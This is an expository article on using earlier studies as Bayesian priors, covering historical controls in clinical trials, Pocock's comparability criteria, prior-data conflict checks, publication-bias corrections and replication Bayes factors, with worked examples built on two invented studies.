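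The way researchers handle their data can also change the Bayes factor. Suppose one team averages three questionnaires and predicts a positive effect on the average. A symmetric prior gives that prediction a probability of one half, so even perfect data can support it only twice as strongly as a model with no prediction. Another team predicts a positive effect on each questionnaire. If the questionnaires are unrelated, the prior probability of that prediction is only one eighth, so the data can support it up to eight times as strongly as the model with no prediction. The second team's study could therefore count for more, although both teams tested the same theory.

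Volker and Klugkist found in simulations that the method works adequately if the studies are large enough to detect the effect. *A tutorial on aggregating evidence from conceptual replication studies* (2024) describes another simulation, in which the method detected more true effects than a random-effects meta-analysis but also produced more false positives. The method also doesn't estimate the size of an effect, which a doctor choosing a treatment would usually need to know.

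### Reading a single study without context

All these methods depend on somebody combining the results afterwards. Until then, readers of study 2 have an estimate of 0.10 and no guidance on how study 1 should change it. Doctors and regulators often have to act on a single new trial, and as Robinson and Goodman found, the report of that trial may cite few of the earlier ones.

Leaving out earlier evidence makes estimates measurably less accurate. *Meta analysis with a single trial* tests priors that describe how treatment effects are distributed in general. Adding such a prior to a single trial reduced the mean squared error for the average effect in the wider population by as much as doubling the sample size would. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) calls it "kind of irresponsible" to ignore the thousands of trials that came before. According to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to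 affirm Bayesian methods*, the biotechnology industry group BIO suggested to the FDA that formally using relevant earlier evidence may be more efficient than requiring several standalone trials, which would also save its members money.

The gain equivalent to doubling the sample shows that a single study's own estimate is often not the best basis for a decision. However, that gain came from a broad prior, so it does not show that giving study 1 its full weight would improve the estimate for study 2.

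Researchers could answer most of this objection by reporting the study's own result first and an updated meta-analysis straight after it, which would give readers both an independent check and the context. Pritsker's practical objection to posterior passing, that every team would have to search the literature, applies here too.

Reporting both results would not help investigators who want to recruit fewer patients by relying on earlier data. Analysing the secukinumab trial alone would have meant giving a placebo to 24 people with a painful disease instead of 6, but it would also have provided four times as many new placebo patients for later meta-analyses.

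## Whether the earlier and the new study measure the same thing

The secukinumab investigators could safely replace new placebo patients with earlier ones only if the earlier patients would have responded about as often in the new trial as they did in their own. Similarly, however carefully researchers ran study 1 in the invented example, it is a good source for a prior only if its effect is close to the one study 2 estimates.

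### What has to match

Two studies are comparable if similar people take part, receive the same treatment or experimental manipulation, and have the same outcome measured at the same time. Mismatches are easy to miss when both studies use the same words. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, gives the example of CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from immune cells. A trial may follow patients from enrolment, and so include those whose cancer progresses while they wait or whose cells the manufacturer fails to produce. A registry may start at the infusion and leave those patients out. Both would report "event-free survival", but the registry's figure would be higher even if the treatment worked equally well.

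Whether an earlier result makes a good prior also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A drug that halves the risk of death might cut deaths from 20% to 10% in an earlier study and from 4% to 2% in a new one. The risk ratio is 0.5 in both, but the difference in risk is 10 percentage points in the first and 2 in the second. A prior based on the earlier ratio would therefore suit the new study, but one based on the earlier difference would predict far too large an effect.

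Even on the same scale, an estimated treatment effect can depend on which other variables are in the statistical model. Suppose half the patients in a randomized trial have severe disease and half have mild disease. Treatment raises the response rate from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 94% in mild ones, an odds ratio of about 4 in each group. In all patients together, the rate rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of only 2.6. For the same patients, an analysis that adjusts for severity would therefore give about 4, and one that doesn't would give 2.6. Both are correct, but using one as the prior for the other would make consistent results appear to conflict.

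In observational studies, adding a variable to the model can change a coefficient a lot. A coefficient for hours of tutoring compares all pupils who had different amounts. After the researcher adds family income, the coefficient compares only pupils with similar family incomes, and it may shrink or change sign.

Researchers can correct for some mismatches. In one of Pan's simulations, 80% of the earlier controls belonged to a group with a better outlook, compared with 50% of the trial's population. Within each group, patients did equally well in both datasets, but the difference in mix raised the earlier controls' overall response rate from 30% to about 34%. Pan compared the controls within each group and averaged the two results, weighting them by the trial's proportions. With the largest set of earlier controls, this reduced the bias in the treatment effect from 1.94 percentage points to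 0.80. The correction requires a record of each patient's group. If the CAR-T registry kept no record of patients who never reached infusion, no statistical method could correct for their absence, and Pan would exclude the registry from the main analysis.

### Control outcomes and treatment effects

Researchers can borrow the outcome of an earlier control group, as in the secukinumab trial, or the difference between treatment and control, as in the invented example. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) explains that borrowing focuses on controls because the experimental treatment is more likely to change between trials. A new drug may have no earlier trials, while dozens of trials may have used the same placebo or standard treatment.

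The outcome in a control group depends on everything that affects those patients, including how ill they were at the start, their other care and how doctors measured their progress. A comparison within a trial removes whatever affects both groups equally. In the three heart-attack trials that Brophy and Joseph analysed, the death rate on streptokinase varied by 3.3 percentage points, from 7.3% to 10.6%. The difference in death rate between t-PA and streptokinase varied by only 1.6 points, from 0.6 points worse on t-PA to 1.0 point better.

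Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* that borrowing treatment effects may be more robust than borrowing the outcomes of a single group. They give the example of studies that enrol patients with different severity. Patients who enter a study when their symptoms are unusually bad tend to improve without treatment, and adjusting for their recorded characteristics may not fully account for this.

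Treatment effects can vary with the people in the study, however well each trial was randomized. A difference between two equal groups also has twice the variance of either group's average, so it is estimated less precisely for the same number of patients per group.

An error in borrowed controls directly biases the estimated treatment effect. The secukinumab prior put the placebo response rate at about 26%. If the true rate in the new trial had been 40%, the estimate after adding six new patients on placebo would still have averaged about 27%, and the trial would have overstated the drug's advantage by about 13 percentage points. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that randomization protects the comparison among the new patients, while the comparison that includes old controls depends on exchangeability.

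### Pocock's criteria

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for combining an earlier control group with a new randomized one. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) quotes all six. *Assessing Clinical Trials* (Gore, 1981) explains the ones on recent trials, patient characteristics and organisation.

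| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The earlier group received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the new controls | A different treatment may give different results |
| It was part of a recent clinical study with the same eligibility rules | Diseases and responses change over time, and patients tend to do better in trials than in ordinary care |
| Both studies evaluated treatment in the same way | A change in measurement can look like a change in health |
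| Important patient characteristics had similar distributions | These characteristics may affect the response |
| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same investigators | Results can differ between organisations |
| Nothing else suggests that the results should differ | Researchers may know of a difference that the other conditions miss |

Pocock's own evidence shows why the conditions are so strict. In 1977 he reported on 19 pairs of consecutive trials that shared a treatment and that researchers might have considered combining. According to Gore, survival on the shared treatment differed at the 2% significance level in four of the pairs. By chance alone, fewer than one pair in 19 would be expected to differ that much, and four or more would do so in only about one in 2,000 sets of 19 pairs. Gore does not report whether every pair met all six conditions, so the result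 is stronger evidence against routinely combining consecutive trials than against the conditions themselves.

Gore warns that "failure to establish bias is not proof that there is no bias," so the other 15 pairs may also have differed, by amounts too small for the trials to detect.

A difference that emerges late can also make the new trial less precise. When the UK's Medical Research Council carried a treatment over from its fifth trial in acute myeloid leukaemia to its sixth, patients on that treatment had significantly different results in the two trials (p < 0.01). Gore says that researchers in this position must abandon the earlier controls. If they have already recruited fewer new controls because they planned to use the old ones, their trial will be less precise than a conventional one.

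### How researchers apply the criteria now

Few sources of earlier data meet all six conditions. Harton and colleagues apply them to controls from electronic health records and find that the condition on organisation and investigators is impossible to meet. Even an outcome as definite as death is hard to measure, because these records can include as few as 30% of deaths.

The FDA has used Pocock's criteria more flexibly, applying them to a study with no randomized control group, although he intended them for supplementing one. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) describes the study, in which all 223 patients received one of two doses of the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR. The company considered a placebo group unethical, so it compared its patients with the control groups from eight earlier trials of other epilepsy drugs. FDA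 staff worked through the criteria for an advisory committee, looking at differences in medication, region and how the studies counted patients who dropped out because of seizures. The committee voted 14 to 0 to accept the approach.

Hatswell and colleagues replace the yes-or-no conditions with questions about outcomes, patients and treatment, so that researchers describe each difference and decide whether they can adjust for it. They advise against adding the answers up into a score, because one major difference can rule out a comparison between studies that otherwise match.

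Data can go out of date quickly. In 63 trials of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel for lung cancer, with more than 10,000 patients, overall survival improved by an average of 0.9% a year. Hatswell and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid docetaxel data more than about ten years old in this disease. Better supportive care can cause this kind of change, as can better diagnosis, since more sensitive scans put milder cases into the same official stage.

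*A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) recommends choosing a high-quality earlier control group and then designing the new study to resemble it as closely as possible. This avoids many known differences between the studies, but it cannot deal with unknown ones. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) reports the statistician Marvin Schneiderman's objection that using historical controls almost assumes that researchers already know everything that determines how patients respond.

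### Checking the prior against the new result

Once the new data arrive, researchers can check whether they agree with the earlier results. A prior implies a prediction about the new data, and prior-data conflict occurs when the actual result would be surprising if the prior were right. The statistician George Box proposed a check of this kind in 1980. In a later version by Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov, researchers assume the prior is right and calculate the probability of a result at least as improbable as the one they observed. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) uses this version as its standard of comparison.

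For the invented example, this is the same calculation as in test-then-pool. The two estimates differ by 0.40, or 1.8 standard errors, and the probability of a difference at least that large is about 0.07. Study 1's estimate is five times study 2's, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The test passes because it has little power. If the true effects in the two studies differed by 0.30, it would detect a conflict only about 27% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true effects would have to differ by 0.63, which is more than the whole effect in study 1. Making study 2 larger would not help much, because study 1's standard error of 0.20 would remain. Even with an infinitely large study 2, the true effects would have to differ by 0.56 for the same chance of detection.

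A surprising result can come from a wrong prior, a wrong model or chance. *Comment* (2008) explains that if the model is wrong, the data would be surprising whatever the value of the unknown quantity, so it recommends checking the model first. Even if the prior and the model are both right, about one result in 20 will fail a test at the 5% level.

Researchers who find that the prior conflicts with the new data can replace it with a vaguer one. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) describes preparing a series of increasingly vague priors in advance and moving along it until the conflict disappears. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) points out that researchers may not need to do anything if the new data are so plentiful that the prior hardly matters. A very vague prior rarely conflicts with the data, but *Bayesian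 Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that it can still bias the analysis.

A stricter approach treats the studies as different until the data show that they are similar. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* examines a design in which researchers add earlier controls only if these pass a test of equivalence with the new ones. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) avoid this all-or-nothing decision in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*. They set the power in a power prior to the probability that the two control groups differ by less than a chosen margin.

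In the invented example, the equivalence approach with a margin of 0.20 gives study 1 a power of about 0.18. The combined estimate is then 0.12, well below the result of full pooling. Researchers must still decide how large a difference is acceptable, but they can defend a margin on medical or psychological grounds.

### Agreement between studies that are not comparable

Two studies can agree perfectly without measuring the same thing. Pan constructed two sets of earlier controls, both with a recorded response rate of 37%, to compare with a trial whose controls had a true rate of 30%. The true rate was 37% in the first set but 30% in the second, where doctors had wrongly recorded a tenth of the non-responders as responders. A mixture prior treated the two sets alike, as any method based only on recorded outcomes must. Someone who knew how the doctors had recorded responses would have excluded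 the second set.

Relying on the mixture prior to handle the problem was not safe either. In another simulation, the earlier study had wrongly recorded a fifth of its non-responders and had 250 controls, compared with the trial's 25.

| Analysis | Average error in the treatment effect | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | -12.1 percentage points | 60.8% |
| Mixture prior | -4.8 | 91.8% |
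| New trial alone | -0.6 | 95.3% |

The mixture prior removed more than half of the error that pooling caused, but excluding the earlier controls removed nearly all of it. Pan chose the recording error and assumed that researchers knew about it, so the simulation shows how much knowing about the error helps but doesn't measure how often researchers know about it.

Current methods rely heavily on outcomes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 159 papers published up to June 2025 and found 218 statistical methods for applying results from one population to another, such as from adults to children. Of these, 184 were Bayesian, and 164 of those weighted the earlier data by how well it agreed with the new data. Some newer methods first adjust for differences in recorded patient characteristics.

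The review found many methods but no consensus on how to assess similarity or how much borrowing is acceptable. Wang and colleagues recommend fixed weights only where there are strong clinical, biological or pharmacological reasons to expect similar results. They say it may be better to analyse the new population's data alone where serious doubts remain.

### How much true effects vary in practice

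Researchers who cannot measure the variation between two studies can look at how much true effects have varied among other studies. In *Predicting the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, Turner and colleagues (2012) analysed 14,886 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane database and used them to predict τ for new ones. For drugs compared with placebo or another control on a subjective outcome, such as pain, the predicted variance (τ²) had a median of 0.12 on the log-odds scale. This corresponds to a τ of about 0.35, or 0.19 in standard-deviation units, close to the 0.20 assumed in the invented example.

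The prediction is a whole distribution, so researchers can use it directly as a prior for τ. It is wide, with 95% of its probability between about 0.04 and 0.9 in standard-deviation units. Using it in the invented example gives a combined estimate of 0.13.

τ depends heavily on the type of outcome. Turner and colleagues found that the variance for deaths from any cause was on average 17% of the variance for other outcomes, which makes τ about 40% as large. A τ of 0.08 would raise the combined estimate to 0.16, though its interval would still include zero. For researchers with several earlier studies, *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) suggests using different values of τ for data of different quality, so that a careful trial counts for more than a poor one of the same size.

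In psychology, the best measurements of variation between studies come from projects in which many laboratories repeat the same experiment with the same materials. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 effects from 13 such projects and found no significant variation between laboratories in 48 of them, although the projects had, on average, only a 43% chance of detecting a small amount of variation. This supports a small τ for laboratories that follow a shared protocol, but two teams that designed their studies separately should expect more variation.

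## What happens when the earlier studies are small or biased

A prior built from an earlier study can mislead researchers even if that study measured exactly the same effect as the new one. They know about the earlier study because a journal published it, and journals prefer significant results. Significant results overstate the true effect on average, especially when the studies are small.

### How a significance filter inflates results

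Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and many teams run studies of the same size as study 1, each with a standard error of 0.20. Their estimates average 0.20, but only the 17% that are above 0.39 are significantly positive. Those average 0.50, two and a half times the true effect. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) compares the significance threshold to a filter that lets only the largest estimates through to publication.

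Larger studies suffer less, as the next table shows for the same true effect of 0.20.

| Participants in each study | Standard error | Share significantly positive | Average estimate among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

If journals publish only positive, significant results, readers should therefore expect an estimate of 0.50 from a study like study 1 when the true effect is 0.20. They should expect nearly the same estimate, 0.47 on average, when there is no effect, so the size of a published estimate from such a study is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

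Suppose ten studies of this kind pass the filter, and each team uses the previous posterior as its prior. The final estimate would be about 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.62, which excludes the true effect of 0.20. Producing those ten would take about 59 studies, and the other 49 would remain unpublished.

Later data outweigh a single wrong prior, and they could outweigh this one too if they were unbiased. Thirteen studies of study 2's size, averaging exactly 0.20, would bring the true effect back inside the interval. That is about 5,200 participants to offset the earlier 1,000. But if the later studies are as small as the first ten and pass through the same filter, each one narrows the interval and leaves the estimate at 0.50.

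### Sceptical priors and the magnesium trials

Researchers who suspect inflation can start from a sceptical prior, centred on no effect and narrow enough to make large effects improbable. With a standard deviation of 0.20, such a prior would halve the estimate from study 1, from 0.50 to 0.25. It would lower the pooled estimate from the ten filtered studies only from 0.50 to 0.45, because together they have ten times the precision of the prior.

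The same weakness appeared in cardiology in the early 1990s, when magnesium looked like a cheap and simple way to prevent deaths after a heart attack. Eight randomized trials with about 3,600 patients gave a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.65, a reduction in the odds of about a third. Then ISIS-4, a trial with 58,050 patients, found no benefit. Within five weeks, 7.6% of the patients who received magnesium had died, compared with 7.2% of those who did not.

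In *Being sceptical about meta-analyses*, Higgins and Spiegelhalter (2002) examined whether a sceptical prior would have restrained the early enthusiasm for magnesium. Under a fixed-effect model it would not have, since a reasonably sceptical prior still left a 97% probability of a worthwhile benefit. The same prior led to a cautious conclusion under a random-effects model, which leaves more uncertainty about the average effect and so gives the prior more influence.

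Without the sceptical prior, the random-effects model still made magnesium appear to save lives. With a flat prior, it gave an average odds ratio of 0.53 even after Higgins and Spiegelhalter added ISIS-4. The ISIS-4 result differed so much from those of the small trials that the estimated between-study variation became large, and the model therefore gave a trial with 58,050 patients little more weight than one with 2,000. This increases the influence of the smallest trials, and if a filter has inflated their results, the model makes the inflation worse. Higgins and Spiegelhalter concluded that neither model was appropriate once the data included ISIS-4.

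Besides selective publication, the conflict could be due to timing. In LIMIT-2, the largest of the eight early trials with 2,316 patients, doctors started magnesium before the clot-dissolving drug, whereas in ISIS-4 they generally started it afterwards. The benefit might also depend on patients' risk of dying without treatment, and the death rate among controls was lower in ISIS-4 than in the early trials as a whole. The MAGIC trial, published in 2002, tested both ideas by giving magnesium early to high-risk patients. Among its 6,213 participants, 15.3% died on magnesium and 15.2% on placebo. This makes timing and risk unlikely explanations and leaves selection or chance, which we can't separate using the trial results alone.

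### How much effects shrink in replication

Projects that repeat many published studies and report every result directly measure how much published effects are inflated. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 replications of studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, and the share of statistically significant results fell from 97% to 36%.

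More recent projects have found declines at least as large. In 2025, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* reported on experiments that used three common laboratory methods. An independent committee accepted 90 replications of 45 experiments as valid. Ratios between group means were a median of 58% lower in the replications, and between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

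*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covered 164 papers from 54 journals in fields from economics to education. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and the effect was smaller for four papers in five. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the original direction.

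Both social science projects also pooled each original result with its replication at face value, as posterior passing would. For the psychology studies, this raised the share of significant results from 36% to 68%. Tyner and colleagues counted 74.8% of papers as successes this way, the highest rate of the 13 methods they tried, and noted that the method is not independent of the original evidence.

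Some of the shrinkage comes from how Tyner and colleagues chose what to replicate, rather than from selection by journals and authors. They chose only positive findings, which would produce some decline even if every study had been published. However, when they collected all the results in 200 papers, about 90% were already significant, so their choice excluded only about a tenth of the results. Differences between some replications and the original studies may also have contributed. For someone building a prior, it makes little difference who did the selecting, since researchers also tend to build on positive findings.

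An inflated estimate also makes the next study too small when researchers use it to choose the sample size. A team that believed study 1's estimate of 0.50 and wanted a 90% chance of detecting it would recruit about 170 people. If the true effect were 0.20, the team would have only a 25% chance of a significant result. Etz and Vandekerckhove think this happened in the psychology project, whose planners based their sample sizes on the original effects. In 64% of the 72 pairs of studies they reanalysed, neither the original nor the replication provided strong evidence for or against an effect.

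Etz and Vandekerckhove declined to use the original results as priors for the replications. An inflated prior predicts a large effect, so when the real effect is modest, the replication data can fit "no effect" better than they fit the prior. With the originals as priors, about 20% of the replications would have provided strong evidence of no effect, compared with none under the broader prior they preferred. An inflated prior can therefore lead a test to reject a real effect, even though it can bias the estimate of that effect upwards.

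### How a community comes to accept a false claim

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled what happens when a field updates on selectively published results. In their model, researchers repeatedly test a claim that is either true or false. In one version, each experiment has an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.

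Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as if journals published every result. A positive result is 16 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so each published positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 16. Each published negative result divides the odds by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20). Updating stops when the claim's probability passes a threshold, such as 99.9% for accepting it or 0.1% for rejecting it.

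Suppose the claim is false and journals publish every positive result but only 5% of negative ones. Out of 1,000 experiments, 50 will be positive and 950 negative, and about 48 of the negative ones will be published. Readers therefore see slightly more positive results than negative ones, and each positive result changes their belief more than a negative one does. On average, each new publication makes them more confident in the false claim. With these error rates, journals would have to publish more than about 9% of negative results for readers to become less confident in it.

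Nissen and colleagues found that the field almost always accepted true claims, regardless of how publication filtered the results. It was more likely to accept false claims when experiments were less reliable. When 40% of tests of a true claim failed to support it, the field would probably accept a false claim unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

Publication bias can be severe. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA. Of 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative studies, only three were published as negative, and another five were published in a way that made them look positive. If 1,000 trials of an ineffective drug produced 50 positive results by chance and were published at the same rates, readers would see about 247 positive reports and 119 negative ones.

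In the model, starting from a more sceptical belief rarely made much difference, because the published results soon outweighed it. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim did not help either when journals published too few negative results. With a false positive rate of 25% and fewer than about 30% of negative results published, the stricter standard made the field more likely to accept false claims. It required a longer series of publications, which reduced the role of luck, but on average each publication moved belief towards the false claim.

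Questionable research practices have a similar effect to the filter. If researchers report a false positive rate of 5% but their methods produce one of 25%, readers give each positive result too much credit. In the model, some false claims were then accepted even when standards were strict and every negative result was published.

The model's readers don't know that journals favor positive results, and they see only whether a result is positive or negative. A reader who knew that journals publish 5% of negative results would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.9 after a positive report, divide them by about 39 after a negative one, and eventually reach the right answer. Fields may also correct themselves to some extent, because negative results become more surprising, and so easier to publish, once most people believe a claim. Early papers in evolutionary ecology all reported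 strong links between bodily symmetry and attractiveness or mating success, while later papers increasingly reported none. Making surprising negative results easier to publish in the model markedly reduced the number of false claims the field accepted but did not eliminate them.

### Subtracting an uncertain bias

Researchers who expect an earlier estimate to be inflated can lower it before using it as a prior. The psychology replications were about half as large as the originals, which suggests subtracting 0.25 from study 1's estimate of 0.50. The right amount is uncertain, so the researcher might give the bias a standard deviation of 0.20. The prior for study 2 then has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.20² + 0.20², or 0.08, which is a precision of 12.5. The combined estimate is

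(12.5 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 112.5 = 0.117

The 95% interval runs from -0.07 to 0.30. The estimate is lower than the 0.144 from a power prior with the same precision, because subtracting the bias accounts for the known direction in which publication usually shifts estimates.

The combined precision of several earlier studies depends on whether they share the same bias. Ten studies like study 1 would have a combined precision of 125 if each had its own independent bias, because the differences would average out. If one filter had inflated all ten by the same unknown amount, their combined precision would be only about 23, and adding more studies could never raise it above 25. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would be almost as overconfident as one who made no correction.

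The figure of 0.25 is the weak point. It is an average from psychology, which may not suit a drug trial, and it combines studies that replicated well with studies that did not replicate at all. The Open Science Collaboration found that strong original evidence predicted successful replication better than the teams' experience or expertise did, so the same subtraction cannot be right for every study.

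### Modelling the publication filter

Instead of guessing the bias, researchers can build the filter into the analysis and calculate the inflation it would cause. This is how Pritsker adapts posterior passing. The adjusted likelihood of a published result is

ordinary likelihood × (chance of publishing that result ÷ average chance of publishing a study of that effect)

If the true effect is small, few studies are published, so the average in the divisor is small and the adjusted likelihood rises. The adjustment therefore shifts probability towards small effects. Pritsker's simplest version uses one chance of publication for significant results and another for the rest. Each study in the chain updates the estimates of those chances, the effect and the between-study variation.

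The next table applies this method to the invented example, assuming that positive, significant results are always published and that study 2 would have been published whatever its result.

| Chance of publishing other results | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

If the chance is 10%, close to the rate for the antidepressant studies, the interval runs from -0.02 to 0.32. If it is zero, study 1's precision falls from 25 to about 4, so the result depends almost entirely on study 2.

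We cannot tell from Study 1 which row is right. Pritsker acknowledges that estimating the filter takes several studies, and that the first analyses in a chain will depend heavily on the filter's prior. That prior should not be vague. Each team also has to pass on a posterior that covers the filter as well as the effect, because otherwise the next team would lose the information about the filter from earlier studies.

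Etz and Vandekerckhove average over four possible filters instead of choosing one. The first has no bias, and the second removes all non-significant results. Under the other two, non-significant results are published at a constant reduced rate, or at a rate that drops as the p-value rises. *Bayesian Bias Correction* (Etz, 2017) gives an example with 25 participants and a t-statistic of 2.2, just above the usual threshold for significance. Without the correction, the data were 2.5 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. With it, they were 1.4 times as probable if there was no effect. Neither figure is strong evidence, but a reader would have taken the first as mild support for the effect.

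When there are many earlier studies, their results can help to estimate how strongly publication depended on statistical significance. *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2023) illustrates this with 27 experiments on violent video games and aggression. An unadjusted meta-analysis gave an average correlation of 0.21, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.25. A conventional selection model, which estimates publication rates from the pattern of p-values, estimated that non-significant results were about 8% as likely to be published as significant ones, and it lowered the average correlation to 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20).

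Maier and colleagues' method, RoBMA, averages over 12 models that differ in whether they include an effect, variation in that effect between studies, and publication bias, so researchers do not have to decide in advance whether to correct for bias.

Critics say that RoBMA overcorrects. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* tests a later version of RoBMA, with more models, in a simulation. The true effects averaged 0.20 and varied widely, and only studies with positive estimates were published. Over 100 runs, the average RoBMA estimate was 0.065. Only 81% of the 95% intervals contained 0.20, and 31% of the runs gave moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero.

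Part of the problem is that RoBMA starts by giving a probability of one half to an average effect of exactly zero. A deeper problem is that a set of positive results could come from a population centred on 0.20 or from one centred near zero with more studies missing, and the published studies alone can hardly distinguish the two. In the simulation, one family of models in RoBMA gave estimates near 0.06 and another gave 0.42. Replication Index argues that researchers should report such disagreements rather than hide them in an average.

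Correcting the results still reduced the error in the simulation. The published estimates averaged about 0.44 and missed the true average by 0.24, while RoBMA missed it by about 0.14. Bayesian Spectacles' *No need to choose* reports that the adjusted estimates were generally closer to the results of real replications than those of an ordinary random-effects meta-analysis, and that they had wider intervals. A corrected meta-analysis is therefore a better source for a prior than an uncorrected one, as long as researchers keep the wider interval in the prior and don't treat a corrected estimate near zero as proof of no effect.

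### Priors from thousands of trials

A prior that describes realistically how large effects tend to be can also counter inflation without a model of the filter. For example, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* derives a broad prior from 23,551 Cochrane trials. It first divides each trial's estimate by its standard error. These ratios vary partly because the true effects differ and partly because of sampling error. Since the size of the sampling error is known, its variance can be subtracted, which leaves the distribution of the true effects relative to the standard errors.

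Most of those ratios are small. In the median trial, the chance of a significant result, given the true effect, was only 13%. Investigators usually plan for a chance of 80% or 90%, but they calculate it by assuming the effect they hope to find. If a trial with a 13% chance reaches significance, its estimate will be about three times too large on average. Across all trials, a result that is just significant typically overstates the effect by a factor of 1.7.

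Applying this prior to study 1 lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.34. Using the resulting distribution as the prior for study 2 gives a combined estimate of 0.15, with an interval from -0.01 to 0.32. The correction is stronger when the evidence is weaker. The original prior would shrink study 2's own estimate by almost half, from 0.10 to about 0.055, but would hardly change an estimate five standard errors from zero.

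*Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* checked single trials against the Cochrane meta-analyses that contain them and found considerable overoptimism among the significant ones. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* that low power also means non-significant results often correspond to important effects. A researcher who treated every non-significant earlier study as evidence of no effect would therefore be too pessimistic.

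The broad prior assumes that study 1 is a typical medical trial, which it may not be. It also assumes that the estimates in the database are unbiased. If a filter has inflated them, the prior will allow for effects that are too large.

A prior based on other treatments also corrects for only one kind of selection. If the earlier study was the only one of its kind, the prior is enough, because the journal's decision to publish depended on an estimate the reader already knows and so adds no information. But if five other teams ran the same study and didn't publish their disappointing results, evidence about this effect is missing, and a prior based on other treatments can't replace it.

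### Using only preregistered results

Researchers can avoid most of these corrections by building priors only from studies whose results were certain to be published. In preregistered studies, investigators record their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. In a registered report, the journal also agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Maier and colleagues applied RoBMA to 28 effects from a large replication project that published all its results, and found evidence that publication bias was absent.

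Registration alone does not prevent bias in the published results. Regulators had a record of all the antidepressant studies, yet most of the negative ones never appeared as negative in a journal. Someone building a prior for an antidepressant would have to use the regulator's files rather than the journals, because the files include the missing studies.

This rule also leaves less evidence for the prior, because many questions have no preregistered study and the older literature has hardly any. If study 1 was not preregistered, the rule excludes it and leaves only study 2's estimate of 0.10. This loses little information here, because study 2 is four times as large. The loss would be greater in a trial of a rare disease, where a small study that was not preregistered may be the only earlier evidence. A prior with an explicit allowance for bias would keep some of that information.

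## How a prior changes what a new result means

After researchers choose a prior and correct it for any bias they suspect, they still have to say what the new study found. In the invented example, one reader could say that study 2 confirmed study 1, another could say that it contradicted study 1, and both could cite a correct calculation.

### Three questions about one result

A reader may want to know what the new data show on their own, what all the data show together, or whether the new data support the earlier claim. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes these questions and adds a fourth, whether the two effects are similar in size, which a test for prior-data conflict addresses. In the invented example, the first three questions have different answers.

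| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does study 2 show on its own? | An effect of 0.10 (interval -0.10 to 0.30), which is inconclusive |
| What do both studies show together? | An effect of 0.18 (interval 0.005 to 0.355), which is probably positive |
| Does study 2 bear out study 1? | No: its result is 6.7 times as probable if there is no effect as if study 1 was right |

### The replication Bayes factor

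The figure of 6.7 is a replication Bayes factor, a measure that the psychologists Verhagen and Wagenmakers proposed in 2014. It compares how well two people would have predicted the new result. A sceptic believes that the effect is exactly zero. A proponent believes the earlier study, and uses its posterior to predict the new one. For normal estimates, *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) gives the formula

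Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + s₁²/s₂²) × exp(-½ × [x₂²/s₂² - (x₂ - x₁)²/(s₁² + s₂²)])

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates from the earlier and the new study, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. In the invented example, this is

√5 × exp(-½ × [1 - 3.2]) = 6.7

Study 2's estimate of 0.10 was one standard error from the sceptic's prediction of about zero, but 1.8 standard deviations from the proponent's prediction of about 0.50. The proponent's prediction was also more spread out because study 1 was imprecise, which made any particular result less probable.

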